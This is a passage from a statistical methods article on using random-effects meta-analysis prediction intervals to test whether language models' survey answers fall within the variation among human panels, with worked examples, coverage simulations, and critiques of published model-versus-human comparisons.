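6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several thousand times, then take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the new true means.

With equal panels, step 3 reduces to a short formula. The researcher draws a number $x$ from the chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom and calculates

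$$\tau^2 = \frac{\sum (y_i - \bar y)^2}{x} - s^2$$

setting negative results to zero. For the four panels the sum of squares is 4, and 46% of the draws are zero. The others include some large values, and these widen the prediction interval to about 55.5 to 62.5. In the stroke example, the Higgins interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.237 to 0.586, and the new method's from 0.195 to 0.767. Noma and Schwarzer do not claim that the interval is exact, only that its parts are exact under the model.

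Bayesian methods add outside information about τ. Suppose that before the survey our researcher considers τ equally likely to be 1.5, 1.9 or 2.8, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile from the 28 benchmarks. Her four means are close together, which is more likely if τ is small, so the probabilities become 48%, 35% and 17%. Averaging the predictions with these weights gives an interval from 54.6 to 63.4. τ can no longer be zero, because no benchmark suggested that panels agree perfectly.

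This prior would fail badly on the eight-panel example because it rules out 4.23, the value those panels suggest. Nearly all the probability would go to 2.8, and the interval would run from 53.1 to 64.9, which excludes the panels at 52 and 65. A sensible prior would spread its probability over a continuous range and allow for values larger than the benchmarks. Even then, the choice of prior matters when there are few panels. Noma and Schwarzer warn that coverage can depend on the prior and may be unsatisfactory in small meta-analyses, citing *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Hamaguchi, Noma and colleagues, 2019). Veroniki and colleagues still advise Bayesian intervals, for example with informative priors, when heterogeneity is small and studies differ in size.

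When panels are equal in size, the textbook interval for a new panel's *observed* mean is simpler because it needs no estimate of τ. It also contains a new panel's true mean at least 95% of the time, because true means vary less than observed ones. For the four panels, it runs from 54.9 to 63.1. The interval is somewhat wider than necessary when sampling error is large compared with τ.

| Method | Four panels that agree | Eight-panel example |
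|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for μ | 57.0 to 61.0 | 55.3 to 62.7 |
| Higgins formula, $k-1$ degrees of freedom | 57.0 to 61.0 | 48.3 to 69.7 |
| Higgins formula, $k-2$ degrees of freedom | 56.3 to 61.7 | 48.0 to 70.0 |
| Noma and Schwarzer | 55.5 to 62.5 | 48.2 to 69.8 |
| Bayesian, three-value prior | 54.6 to 63.4 | 53.1 to 64.9 |
| Textbook interval for an observed mean | 54.9 to 63.1 | 47.9 to 70.1 |

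With eight panels and high heterogeneity, every method except the one with the badly chosen prior gives nearly the same answer. The choice of method matters more with four panels that agree, where it could determine whether a model's score of 62 falls inside the prediction interval for a new human panel.

### How often the intervals succeed in simulations

Nagashima and colleagues measured coverage by simulating 25,000 meta-analyses for each setting. In one group of simulations, they used 3 to 25 studies of very unequal precision. The Higgins interval covered a new study's true value about 90% of the time instead of 95%. When τ² was 0.01, the smallest value they tried, the Hartung–Knapp variant's coverage ranged from 86.0% to 93.3%. The bootstrap interval's coverage stayed close to 95%, with a low of 93.6% for three studies and a τ² of 0.01.

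In their other simulations, the simpler methods (the Higgins interval and its variants) had nearly the intended coverage when there were at least five studies of similar size and I² was about 91%. The variants did worse when one study was much larger than the rest, even when heterogeneity was high. Partlett and Riley had likewise found good coverage when studies were similar in size and I² was above 30%. Outside those conditions, coverage in their simulations fell as low as 78%, Veroniki and colleagues report.

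Noma and Schwarzer simulated 5,000 meta-analyses for each scenario, first with 5 and 10 studies and τ² between 0.01 and 0.20, then with 4 to 20 studies and τ² fixed at 0.10 or 0.20. Coverage for the Higgins interval and similar methods fell well below 95%, most clearly with five studies and small to moderate heterogeneity. The bootstrap's coverage was generally close to 95%. The new method generally matched or exceeded the bootstrap's coverage, sometimes going slightly above 95%, and its intervals were usually only a little wider.

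Mátrai and colleagues also found that the bootstrap kept its average coverage near 95% with as few as three studies. They had proposed none of these methods, so they had less reason than the inventors to choose favourable conditions. They tested 3,024 scenarios, with 3 to 100 studies each. The Higgins interval covered nearly 100% of new true values with three studies, but its coverage fell below 95% as the number of studies increased. Coverage was still two or three percentage points short at 100 studies when I² averaged 33%, but was close to 95% by 15 studies when I² averaged 71%.

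Large survey panels usually have a higher I² than these medical examples. If the panels are also equal in size, we can calculate the coverage of the Higgins interval directly by averaging over the chi-square distribution of their spread. The next table shows this coverage for panels of 400 people with a standard deviation of 25.

| Panels | True τ | Average coverage | How often the estimate of τ is zero | Coverage when it is zero |
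|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 95% | 18% | 78% |
| 8 | 1.9 | 91% | 5% | 40% |
| 16 | 1.9 | 93% | 0.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 4.23 | 96% | 3% | 43% |
| 8 | 4.23 | 95% | Under 0.1% | 19% |

When τ is 1.9, four panels appear to do better than eight only because their multiplier is larger (4.30 versus 2.45), which makes most of their intervals much wider than necessary. Using $k-1$ degrees of freedom would lower coverage for four panels to about 91%.

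### What an average of 95% hides

The 95% in the first row of the table is an average over two situations. The interval contains a new panel's true mean 78% of the time when the four panels give a zero estimate, and about 99% of the time when the estimate is positive. A researcher has only one set of panels, and 95% doesn't describe her interval well in either situation. If her estimate is zero, she should distrust the narrow interval.

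The variation is less visible when the estimate is positive. Suppose τ is 4.23 and many researchers each recruit eight panels of 400. About 38% of their Higgins intervals would contain more than 99% of all panels' true means, and about 6% would contain less than 80%. A single researcher could not reliably tell from her data which kind of interval she had.

Mátrai and colleagues found the same pattern with every method they tested. In one scenario with five studies and an I² of 71%, about 60% of the bootstrap intervals covered more than 99% of the true values. A few covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. A method can therefore average 95% coverage and still rarely produce an interval with coverage close to 95%. In scenarios with low heterogeneity, a cluster of Higgins intervals had about 40% coverage, which they attribute to heterogeneity estimates of zero.

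They therefore would not present a prediction interval with fewer than 15 studies, and they recommend at least 30 when I² is below 50%. Earlier recommendations put the minimum at three to five. The recommendations differ partly because they apply different standards. Three to five studies can be enough for correct coverage on average, but making each individual interval reliable takes many more.

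Cochrane's advice is closer to the lower figures. In the Cochrane Handbook chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues call prediction intervals useful for showing variation between studies. According to Mátrai and colleagues, the Handbook encourages their use when there are at least five studies and no funnel plot asymmetry (small studies giving systematically different results from large ones). RevMan now estimates τ² by restricted maximum likelihood by default. When it uses the Hartung–Knapp confidence interval, it calculates the prediction interval with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

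That choice makes RevMan's prediction and confidence intervals coincide when it estimates τ² as zero, and a reader could mistake this for evidence that all panels agree. RevMan can also report a confidence interval for τ², which would show how uncertain that estimate is. In the four-panel case, "τ is estimated as 0, with a 95% interval from 0 to 4.1" is much more informative than the narrow prediction interval. Veroniki and colleagues suggest comparing at least two or three methods, especially with fewer than ten studies.

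### Panels of different kinds, and panels that overlap

All these coverage figures except some from Mátrai and colleagues assume that the panels' true means follow a normal distribution. With a mixture of probability and opt-in panels, the distribution could instead have two peaks. Suppose half of all panels have true means around 55.5 and the other half around 62.5, with a standard deviation of 2.18 within each kind, as in the earlier split of the eight panels. The overall standard deviation is 4.12. A normal distribution with that standard deviation needs 8.1 points on either side of 59 to contain 95% of panels, but this mixture needs only 7.1, so the normal interval would be slightly too wide.

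This agrees with simulations by Mátrai and colleagues, in which skewed and two-peaked distributions had little effect on average coverage and a uniform distribution raised it. The mixture causes a different problem, because μ now depends on which panels the researchers chose to buy. With four of each kind, the average would be about 59. With six opt-in and two probability panels, and no change in anyone's opinion, it would be about 60.8, almost exactly model A's answer of 61.

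Rare outliers are harder to handle. In Pew's 2015 comparison, one sample in nine was far from the rest on the question about antibiotics. If one provider in nine were like that in general, there would be a 39% chance that eight panels included none of them. An interval computed from those eight panels would be narrow and would miss about one future panel in nine, and no method could detect the missing outliers from those data. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) proposes an interval that can extend further on one side than the other. In simulations, it typically had the intended coverage with more than three studies and reflected skewness in sets of 20 or fewer. It may help when the panel results already have a long tail.

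Panels may also depend on one another if their providers buy respondents from the same aggregator, a company that combines several sources. The shared people themselves have little effect on this dependence. If two panels of 400 share 100 members, their observed means have a correlation of only about 0.02 in the eight-panel example, because sampling error is a small part of the variance.

Shared recruitment matters more, because it can make the panels' true means similar. If every pair of true means has a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of the average over $k$ equal panels is

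$$\rho\tau^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\tau^2 + s^2}{k}$$

Adding panels shrinks only the second term. With a τ of 4.23, eight panels of 400 and a correlation of 0.3, chosen for illustration, the average has a true standard error of 2.67. The usual formula would give about 1.33, because the correlation also makes the panels look more alike. A 95% confidence interval based on that figure would contain μ only about 72% of the time.

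The prediction interval is less affected, and whether it is affected at all depends on the new panel. If the ninth panel uses the same aggregators as the other eight, it shares their errors, and the interval keeps roughly its usual coverage. If it recruits independently, coverage falls to about 88%. Researchers cannot detect this correlation from the observed means, because eight closely related panels look just like eight independent panels with a smaller τ. They have to ask providers where respondents come from and, if possible, check for duplicates.

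### Dividing 3,200 respondents among panels

A researcher who can afford 3,200 respondents must decide how many panels to divide them among. The table shows the half-widths of the confidence and prediction intervals for several choices, using the Higgins formula for a new panel's true mean. The calculations use a standard deviation of 25 for individual ratings and treat the estimate of τ as correct. The third column shows how uncertain an estimate of 4.23 would still be.

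| Panels | Respondents in each | 95% interval for τ | Confidence interval, τ = 4.23 | Prediction interval, τ = 4.23 | Prediction interval, τ = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 2.3 to 16.1 | ± 6.9 | ± 20.4 | ± 9.3 |
| 8 | 400 | 2.6 to 8.9 | ± 3.7 | ± 11.0 | ± 5.0 |
| 16 | 200 | 2.9 to 6.9 | ± 2.4 | ± 9.4 | ± 4.3 |
| 32 | 100 | 3.0 to 6.0 | ± 1.8 | ± 8.8 | ± 4.0 |
| No limit | | 4.23 exactly | 0 | ± 8.3 | ± 3.7 |

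Going from four panels to eight, with the same total number of respondents, nearly halves the width of both intervals. Each panel's mean becomes less precise, but sampling error contributes so little that this hardly matters. Doubling again to 16 panels narrows the confidence interval by about a third, but it narrows the prediction interval, which is already close to its floor of 8.3 points, by only 1.6 points.

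The number of panels needed therefore depends on the claim. For the average claim about model A with a margin of 5 points, four panels are too few. The 90% interval for the difference would extend 5.2 points to either side, so even a model whose answer exactly equalled the human average would fail. With eight panels, the result for model A is undecided, as before. With 16 panels and the same average, its interval would end at 4.2 points and it would pass.

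For the panel claim, if τ is 4.23, more panels would not change the verdict on model B, because its seven-point difference is below the floor. If τ is 1.9, model B would pass with four panels but fail with eight. Four panels would pass even a model nine points from the average, although providers disagreed by no more than is typical. The interval is that wide mostly because the multiplier is large, not because people disagree.

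The table favors many small panels, but it doesn't account for the cost and difficulty of obtaining them. Each provider may charge a set-up fee or require a minimum order, and 16 independent sources may be hard to find. The largest comparisons of American panels described above used six to nine samples, some of them from the same provider. Sixteen samples from nine providers, some of which buy from the same aggregator, would provide less information than 16 independent panels.

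Eight panels of equal size are a reasonable aim for a large survey. When providers differ as much as in the eight-panel example, the Higgins interval has about the right average coverage. When they agree more closely, the textbook interval for an observed mean is a safe substitute. With fewer than five panels, researchers would do better to print each panel's mean beside the model's answer, along with the confidence interval for τ. A reader who sees 58, 58, 60 and 60 next to a model's 62 can tell that the model's answer is higher than all four panel means and that four panels are a very small sample.

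## What changes when the claim covers many questions or the spread of answers?

So far we have tested a model's average answer to a single question. Most comparisons use many questions, and a researcher who repeats the single-question test on each of them will find failures even among real human panels. With 20 questions and a 95% prediction interval for each, a new panel has a 5% chance of falling outside any given interval, so we expect it to fall outside one of them. If the questions are independent, its chance of falling inside all 20 is

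$$0.95^{20} = 0.36$$

A rule that a model must fall inside every interval would therefore reject almost two out of three human panels.

### Answers that move together

The expected number of failures is one even if the questions are related, but the 36% figure assumes they are independent. Panels have habits, such as saying yes to everything, that affect many answers at once, so failures cluster in a few panels.

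Suppose we knew μ and τ exactly for every question, and a panel's distances from μ on any two questions had a correlation of 0.5. The chance of falling inside all 20 intervals would be 58%, up from 36% under independence. Panels that missed at least one interval would miss 2.4 on average, compared with 1.6 under independence. With a perfect correlation, 95% of panels would fall inside every interval and the other 5% would miss them all.

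A model that is too lenient about everything may also fail on ten questions for one reason, and those ten failures are much weaker evidence than ten unrelated ones. Measuring such a habit directly can help. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, measures their tendency to agree by averaging answers to statements worded in opposite directions, so that their actual views cancel out. Researchers could calculate this average for each panel and for the model, then compare the results as they would on any other question.

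### Intervals that all hold at once

Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that they all contain their targets at once with a stated probability, such as 95%. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error equally among the questions. With 20 questions, each gets 0.25%, so the researcher computes 99.75% intervals. The chance that at least one interval misses its target is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, however the questions are related.

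This widens the interval much more when there are few panels. In the eight-panel example, the multiplier rises from 2.365 to 4.59, and the prediction interval for a new panel's observed mean widens from 47.9–70.1 to 37.5–80.5, so even model C, at 73, would pass. With an unlimited number of panels, the multiplier would rise only from 1.96 to 3.02.

A method that accounts for the correlations can use narrower intervals, though the gain may be small. With known τ and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of questions, the multiplier would be 2.91 instead of 3.02.

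Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, use such a method. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option, against archived answers from Pew's American Trends Panel. Their simultaneous bands are for 26 human shares, each the percentage of a group choosing one of two answers, from three waves of the survey. They build them as follows:

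1. Draw a new sample of people from the respondents in a wave, with replacement, and recalculate all of that wave's shares.
2. Subtract the original value from each new share and divide by its standard error.
3. Keep only the largest of these distances, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat many times, and find the distance that the largest one exceeds in only 0.05/3, or 1.7%, of the repetitions.
5. Extend the band for each share by that many standard errors on either side.

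Each draw keeps a person's answers together, so the largest distance reflects how answers to different questions are related. Dividing by three is a Bonferroni correction for the three waves, and all 26 bands should hold at once about 95% of the time.

These bands cover only the chance selection of respondents from one source, not differences between panels. This omission hardly matters for Jev's worst error. Among women who said that traditional values described them well, 62.4% thought men and women were basically similar in what they are good at in the workplace. Jev's figure was 19.7%, a gap of 42.7 points, which is more than five times the largest τ in the benchmark comparison. But Jev was 6.7 points too high on whether the country would be more politically divided in 2050, and a new human panel could plausibly be that far from the average if τ were at the median of 3.5 points.

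Applying the same method to differences between panels would mean resampling panels instead of people. Eight panels are too few to reliably estimate the 190 pairwise correlations among twenty questions.

### Leaving out one panel at a time

Instead of requiring a model to pass on every question, researchers can ask how often real panels pass. Willis and Riley (2017), in *Measuring the statistical validity of summary meta‐analysis and meta‐regression results*, describe a similar check for medical studies. They pool all the studies but one, compare the result with the omitted study, and repeat until they have omitted each study once. For panels and a list of questions, the procedure could be:

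1. Omit one panel. For each question, calculate a 95% prediction interval for an observed mean from the other seven.
2. Record the share of questions on which the omitted panel falls inside the interval.
3. Repeat for every panel, which gives eight shares.
4. Calculate the model's share against each of the eight sets of intervals and take the average.
5. Compare the model's share with those of the panels.

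On the question about the action, each of the eight panels falls inside the interval calculated from the other seven. The lowest panel, at 52, is inside an interval that runs from 50.4 to 69.6. Models A and B fall inside all eight of these intervals, and model C falls inside none. These are textbook intervals for an observed mean. Nagashima and colleagues consider the Higgins formula valid only with at least 25 studies, and each interval here comes from seven panels.

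Suppose the eight panels answered 20 questions. Four panels fall inside all 20 intervals, three fall inside 19, and one, with many people who habitually answer yes, falls inside only 15. The average rate is 95%, as it should be. A model that falls inside 18 would fail on two questions but still do better than one of the human panels.

A model that falls inside only 14 of the intervals would rank below every human panel. If the questions were independent, a human panel would do this badly only about 3 times in 10,000. That calculation overstates the evidence against the model, because it also gives a probability of only 26 in 10,000 for the result of the yes-saying panel, which is human. The panels' own shares provide a fairer comparison because they reflect how failures cluster.

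However, eight panels allow only a coarse comparison. If the model were exchangeable with the panels, it would be equally likely to take any of the nine places, so its probability of coming last would be 1 in 9, or 11%. This is the smallest probability the ranking can give, however many questions researchers add. Lowering it to 1 in 20 would take 19 panels. The 1 in 9 is exact only if researchers score all nine the same way, each against intervals from the other eight, and ties for last place weaken the evidence.

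Ranking also ignores distance. If eight panels each fall inside 15 to 20 intervals, a model ranks last whether it falls inside 2 or 14. Researchers should therefore report all nine shares, because a reader who sees the model at 2 can reasonably conclude more than its rank alone supports.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) omitted each of four human raters in turn and checked whether that rater or a language model was closer to the average of the other three. In 160 comparisons across 40 statements, the model was closer in 36, the omitted rater was closer in 10, and 114 were ties. This is good evidence that the model tracks the average rating, but it doesn't show that the model behaves like a rater, because individual raters vary around the average and a model without that variation has an advantage in this test.

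### The spread of individual answers

Suppose 41% of a panel rate the action 0 and 59% rate it 100, so the panel's mean is 59. A model that answers 59 on every run matches the mean exactly, although nobody in the panel gave a rating near 59. A prediction interval for the mean can't reveal this difference in spread, because it uses the spread of individual ratings only to allow for sampling error.

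In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the spread in human answers a model reproduces over repeated runs. They converted 258 commonsense reasoning experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models, running each trial 10 times. To compare spread, they set the temperature to 1.0 and calculated how much the answers to each item varied across people and across runs. GPT-5.2 reproduced 72% of human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%.

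Models with very different spreads can be about equally good at predicting averages. In the main comparison, the squared correlation with human averages on text experiments was 0.51 for GPT-5.2 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.7. (Random halves of the human participants gave 0.93 after a correction for their smaller size.)

On a yes-or-no question, the share who say yes determines both the average and the spread. A model that always gives the same answer has a yes share of 0% or 100%. In one of the experiments, people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only 18% of the 11 participants said yes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 said yes on every run.

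Researchers can also ask a model to state how people's answers would be distributed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these stated distributions were much closer to the human answers than repeated runs were. On text experiments, the median distance was 0.11 for stated distributions and 0.29 for repeated runs, where 0 means identical distributions. But Wu and colleagues point out that the two methods measure different things. A stated distribution is a prediction about people, and its accuracy doesn't mean that the model's own answers vary as people's do.

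*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a 2024 study that had already found little or no variation in GPT-3.5's repeated answers to several social-science questions. Researchers often try to increase the variation by telling the model to answer as different people, using descriptions called personas. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that studies consistently find that samples simulated this way still vary too little.

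The size of the shortfall in spread depends on the data. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared persona-based predictions with human answers in four datasets. The median ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one was 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 in three of them, and 0.99 in the fourth, a survey about the 2016 American election.

A model can match the spread of human answers without predicting each person's answer correctly. Shuffling the predictions among participants would leave the mean and spread unchanged, but each prediction would belong to the wrong person. In one dataset, further training on human answers raised the model's spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but made the model worse at predicting how particular people would depart from the average on particular questions.

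A model can also match the human mean but get the shape of the distribution wrong. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, tested models on an unpublished 2010 experiment about buying instant noodles in Korea, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Their baseline was the overall distribution of human purchases, ignoring the experimental conditions. No model came closer than this baseline to the human distributions of purchase quantities, not even the models that matched the human means well.

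A narrow spread in the simulated answers may be harmless for a claim about the average, but it causes problems when researchers use those answers to plan a survey. The number of respondents needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. If the simulated standard deviation were 38% of the true one, the planned survey would have only about a seventh of the respondents it needed.

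### Intervals for a standard deviation

Human panels differ in the spread of their answers as well as the average, so a claim that a model matches the spread of human answers needs its own confidence and prediction intervals. Ecologists already pool measures of spread. In *One dataset, four meta-analyses*, Lacza, Mizuno and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of random-effects model to compare both the average yields of organic and conventional cereal farming and how much those yields varied.

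For a standard deviation, it is better to do the calculation on the logarithm and convert the limits back. This prevents an interval from extending below zero, and it treats half and double the usual spread as equally far from normal. For panel $i$, with $n_i$ respondents and a standard deviation of $SD_i$, the values to pool are

$$y_i = \ln(SD_i) + \frac{1}{2(n_i-1)}, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{1}{2(n_i-1)}$$

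The added term corrects a small bias, as in the formula for the ratio of two standard deviations in *Do all individuals benefit equally from non‐surgical periodontal therapy?*. With 400 respondents, it changes the result by about 0.1%, much less than the standard error of about 3.5%. The formula for $s_i^2$ assumes that answers are roughly normally distributed. If many people choose the ends of the scale, researchers can estimate the standard error by resampling respondents instead.

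Suppose that on another question the eight panels have standard deviations of 22, 23, 24, 24, 25, 26, 27 and 29. Their average, computed on the log scale and converted back, is 24.9. The confidence interval for the average runs from 23.1 to 26.9, and the Higgins prediction interval for a new panel's true standard deviation runs from 20.1 to 30.9. A model would need at least 81% of the average human spread to fall inside the prediction interval. A model with 72% would have a standard deviation of about 18, which is below the interval.

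Estimating the model's own spread also requires enough runs. With ten runs, the standard error of its standard deviation is about 24%, too large to distinguish 72% from 100% on a single question. The percentages from CogGym are more reliable because they combine many items. More runs make the estimate of spread more precise but don't make the model's answers more varied.

Lacza and colleagues also describe a measure that divides the standard deviation by the mean, which suits quantities such as crop yields, whose spread usually grows with their average. It suits most rating scales poorly, because their zero point is arbitrary. However, the mean does limit the spread when it is near either end of a rating scale. A panel that averages 95 out of 100 can't have a standard deviation above 21.8, so a model that gets the mean wrong may get the spread wrong for that reason alone.

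### Intervals for the share choosing an option

A standard deviation doesn't describe the whole distribution, so researchers may also want to compare the share of people who choose each option. They usually do this on the log odds scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share. Suppose that in the eight panels, the shares of people who give an action the highest rating are 4%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 16%.

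| Scale for the calculation | Confidence interval | Prediction interval, observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 5.2% to 11.8% | −1.5% to 18.5% |
| Log odds | 5.3% to 11.4% | 2.3% to 23.1% |

The choice of scale hardly affects the confidence interval, but on the percentage scale the prediction interval includes negative shares, which are impossible. A model that never gave the highest rating would therefore pass on the percentage scale and fail on the log-odds scale. The log-odds figures are approximate because the formula for equal panels ignores differences in precision, and a share of 4% is less precise on the log-odds scale than a share of 16%.

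The log odds are undefined if nobody in a panel chooses the option. metafor's *Calculate Effect Sizes and Outcome Measures* describes a common solution, which is to add one half to each count in a table that contains a zero. Another approach is to model the counts directly. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed binomial endpoints* (2024) does this for laboratory control groups whose results vary more than expected from chance alone, and the package predint calculates such intervals.

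Testing every option on a five-point scale requires five intervals for a single question, so it raises the same problem as testing many questions and needs the same corrections.

A model could have the correct share for every option on every question and still combine the answers wrongly. In one survey that Wu and Xiao used, 52.1% of respondents had credit-card debt and 40.6% had a car loan. Those figures are compatible with any overlap from 0 to 40.6%, and the actual overlap was 28.0%. When Jev generated one answer and then used it to predict the other, only 16.1% of its simulated people had both debts, partly because it underestimated how many people had each kind. If several panels had asked both questions, researchers could calculate a prediction interval for the overlap as they would for any other share.

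## What have published comparisons of models with people used as their standard?

A study can compare a model with a single human result that has no allowance for variation, with a result that includes the sampling error of one source, or with a result that also includes differences between sources, as the confidence and prediction intervals for the eight panels do. Several recent studies use one of the first two standards, including one that draws on a project with data from many laboratories.

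### A single human value

Early comparisons measured how closely a model's answers agreed with those of one human sample. For example, Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 in 2023. This figure does not show how well a second human sample would have agreed with the first.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, applied a stricter test by asking whether a model's answers would lead researchers to the same conclusions as people's answers. They used an experiment in which 522 people, recruited through Prolific, rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For 244 of them, each headline carried a label giving an AI system's verdict. For every human rating, the researchers gave each of three models a description of the person, the headline and any label. They then ran the same statistical analysis on the models' ratings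 as on the human ones.

People rated headlines that suited their own political side 0.50 points higher than headlines that suited the other side. The gap was 0.43 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Google's Gemma 2 and about zero for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. The labels raised people's ratings slightly. Hoq and Weninger measured this effect by partial eta-squared (η²), the share of variance that the labels explain after excluding variance explained by other factors. Partial η² was 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2, 0.001 for Gemma and 0.168 for Llama. They concluded that GPT-5.2 matched the human scale, that Gemma underestimated the effect, and that model data are "not interchangeable with human samples".

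Llama's effect is so large that almost any standard would reject it, but the distinction between GPT-5.2 and Gemma is less secure. For two groups of similar size, η² converts roughly to Cohen's d:

$$d \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{\eta^2}{1-\eta^2}}$$

This gives 0.11 for people, 0.09 for GPT-5.2, 0.06 for Gemma and 0.90 for Llama. In the multi-laboratory projects described earlier, the median τ for effects was 0.06. If the average over panels were 0.11 and τ were 0.06, about 95% of panels would have true effects between −0.01 and 0.23. GPT-5.2 and Gemma are both inside that range, and so is a model that ignores the labels. The real range would be wider, because 0.11 is an estimate from one sample. The conversion is also approximate, because each person rated several headlines. Still, this effect gives little reason to say that GPT-5.2 matches people and Gemma doesn't. The evidence against Gemma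 comes from its other results, such as the small gap between political sides.

### Two sets of texts from one collection

A second human sample gives some idea of how much human results vary. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* used this approach for writing. For each of five kinds of text, such as news reports and academic introductions, seven open models wrote texts of about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) from a description of the situation. The researchers counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in each text, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only when two collections have the same distribution of features.

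*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* set the limit for the models at the upper end of the distances between pairs of non-overlapping sets of human text from the same collection. It reports that the models deviated from the human baseline in every setup. Which model came closest depended on the kind of text, and larger models were not consistently closer.

The limit falls towards zero as the sets of texts grow, because two large random sets from one collection are nearly identical. With enough texts in each set, even a trivial difference exceeds the limit. The confidence interval for all 3,200 respondents in the eight-panel example has the same weakness.

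The human collections were also narrow. All the news reports came from the BBC, and all the academic introductions came from papers at one conference series between 2009 and 2018. Articles from another outlet might well differ from the BBC's by more than two sets of BBC articles differ from each other, so they could also fail the test even though people wrote them. The study is good evidence that the models don't write like the BBC, but a claim about human news writing in general would need texts from several outlets.

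### Can a model score higher than a second human sample?

In *Probable but Not Valid* (October 2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reported that, on one overall measure, the best language model came closer to a human sample than a second human sample did, a result that is easy to misread. The paper extends their earlier audit of simulated survey respondents and covers 47 generative models, which write out their answers, and 14 decision models, which return a probability for each answer option, as Jev does.

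The human data are the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about their work performance, their engagement and their attitudes to change. The researchers selected 100 of these people and gave each model eleven facts about each person, such as age, education and position. The model then answered all 68 items as that person. To compare the 100 simulated respondents with real people, they calculated a Psychometric Similarity Score, which runs from 0 to 1:

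$$PSS = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G$$

$D$ measures how similar the distributions of answers to each item are, and $C$ measures how similar the patterns of correlations between items are. $R$ compares how consistently the items of one questionnaire measure the same thing. $M$ compares a single indirect effect, which is how strongly attitudes to change are linked to performance through engagement. $G$ compares differences between demographic groups.

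The researchers first scored everything against all 263 people. The best model, MiniMax M3, reached 0.813, and the real answers of the 100 selected people reached 0.886. But those 100 people are among the 263, which inflates their score. In a check from the earlier audit that avoided this overlap, 53 people scored against the other 210 reached 0.825.

They then scored everything against the 100 selected people alone. For a human comparison, they drew 100 people from the remaining 163 and repeated the draw 20 times. These human samples scored 0.79 on average and ranged from 0.76 to 0.84. The best model on this measure, MiniMax M2.7, also reached 0.84, and eight of the 47 generative models scored above the human average.

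| Component | Second human sample | MiniMax M2.7 | Contribution to the model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions of answers | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Correlations between items | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Indirect effect | 0.56 | 0.95 | +0.08 |
| Demographic differences | 0.53 | 0.65 | +0.01 |
| Total score | 0.79 | 0.84 | +0.05 |

The last column multiplies each difference by the component's weight. Judging by the totals, the remaining component, consistency, contributes almost nothing. The model's lead comes from the indirect effect, which is a single number and very noisy in samples of 100. Two samples of real people differed on it by about 0.22 on average, while the model was off by about 0.03. Without this component, and with the other weights scaled up, the second human sample would score about 0.85 and the model about 0.81.

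MiniMax M2.7's score is also the highest of 47, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high by chance. The human figure of 0.79 is an average. Comparing the highest model score with the highest of the 20 human draws would give a tie, because that draw also reached 0.84.

On the distributions of answers, the second human samples scored 0.99 on average, while no language model scored above 0.90. This component is the closest to what "matches people" usually means, because it concerns the answers people actually gave.

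Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that with 100 respondents the score can't rank the best models against real people. Their evidence supports this, but it wouldn't support the claim that a model resembles people better than people do. They recommend that other researchers also compare simulated samples with a second human sample of the same size, to show how much of a score is sampling noise.

However, all 263 people in the two human samples answered the same online survey, which Šarkauskaitė ran in 2020 for her master's thesis. The range of 0.76 to 0.84 therefore reflects sampling error within one source and leaves out differences between panels. It also understates the sampling error, because each draw took 100 of the same 163 people. Any two draws had about 61 people in common. A simple average would vary only about 62% as much across these draws as across independent samples of 100.

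Suppose another team had recruited 100 Lithuanian employees through a different provider. The true averages and correlations for this source would probably differ somewhat from those of the first, so the new sample would likely score below 0.79. More than eight models might then outscore the human sample, without any model having improved. The new sample's score on the distributions of answers would be the most useful result. If it were still close to 0.99, we could be more confident that the models differ from Lithuanian employees in general and not only from the people in this survey.

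The scores have proved sensitive to how answers are coded. The first version of the earlier audit reversed people's answers to negatively worded items, so that a high value always meant a positive attitude, but did not reverse the models' answers. Among the 36 models that could be re-ranked, correcting this raised scores by a median of 0.09, almost twice MiniMax M2.7's lead over the second human sample. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini fell from first place to tenth.

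Scores also change between versions of a model. In eight of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than the newest release in the earlier audit, and in five of them the drop was larger than sampling noise would explain. Claude Opus's score fell from 0.74 in version 4.8 to 0.61 in version 5.5, although most of that drop came from the noisy indirect effect.

### Other people's answers as a baseline

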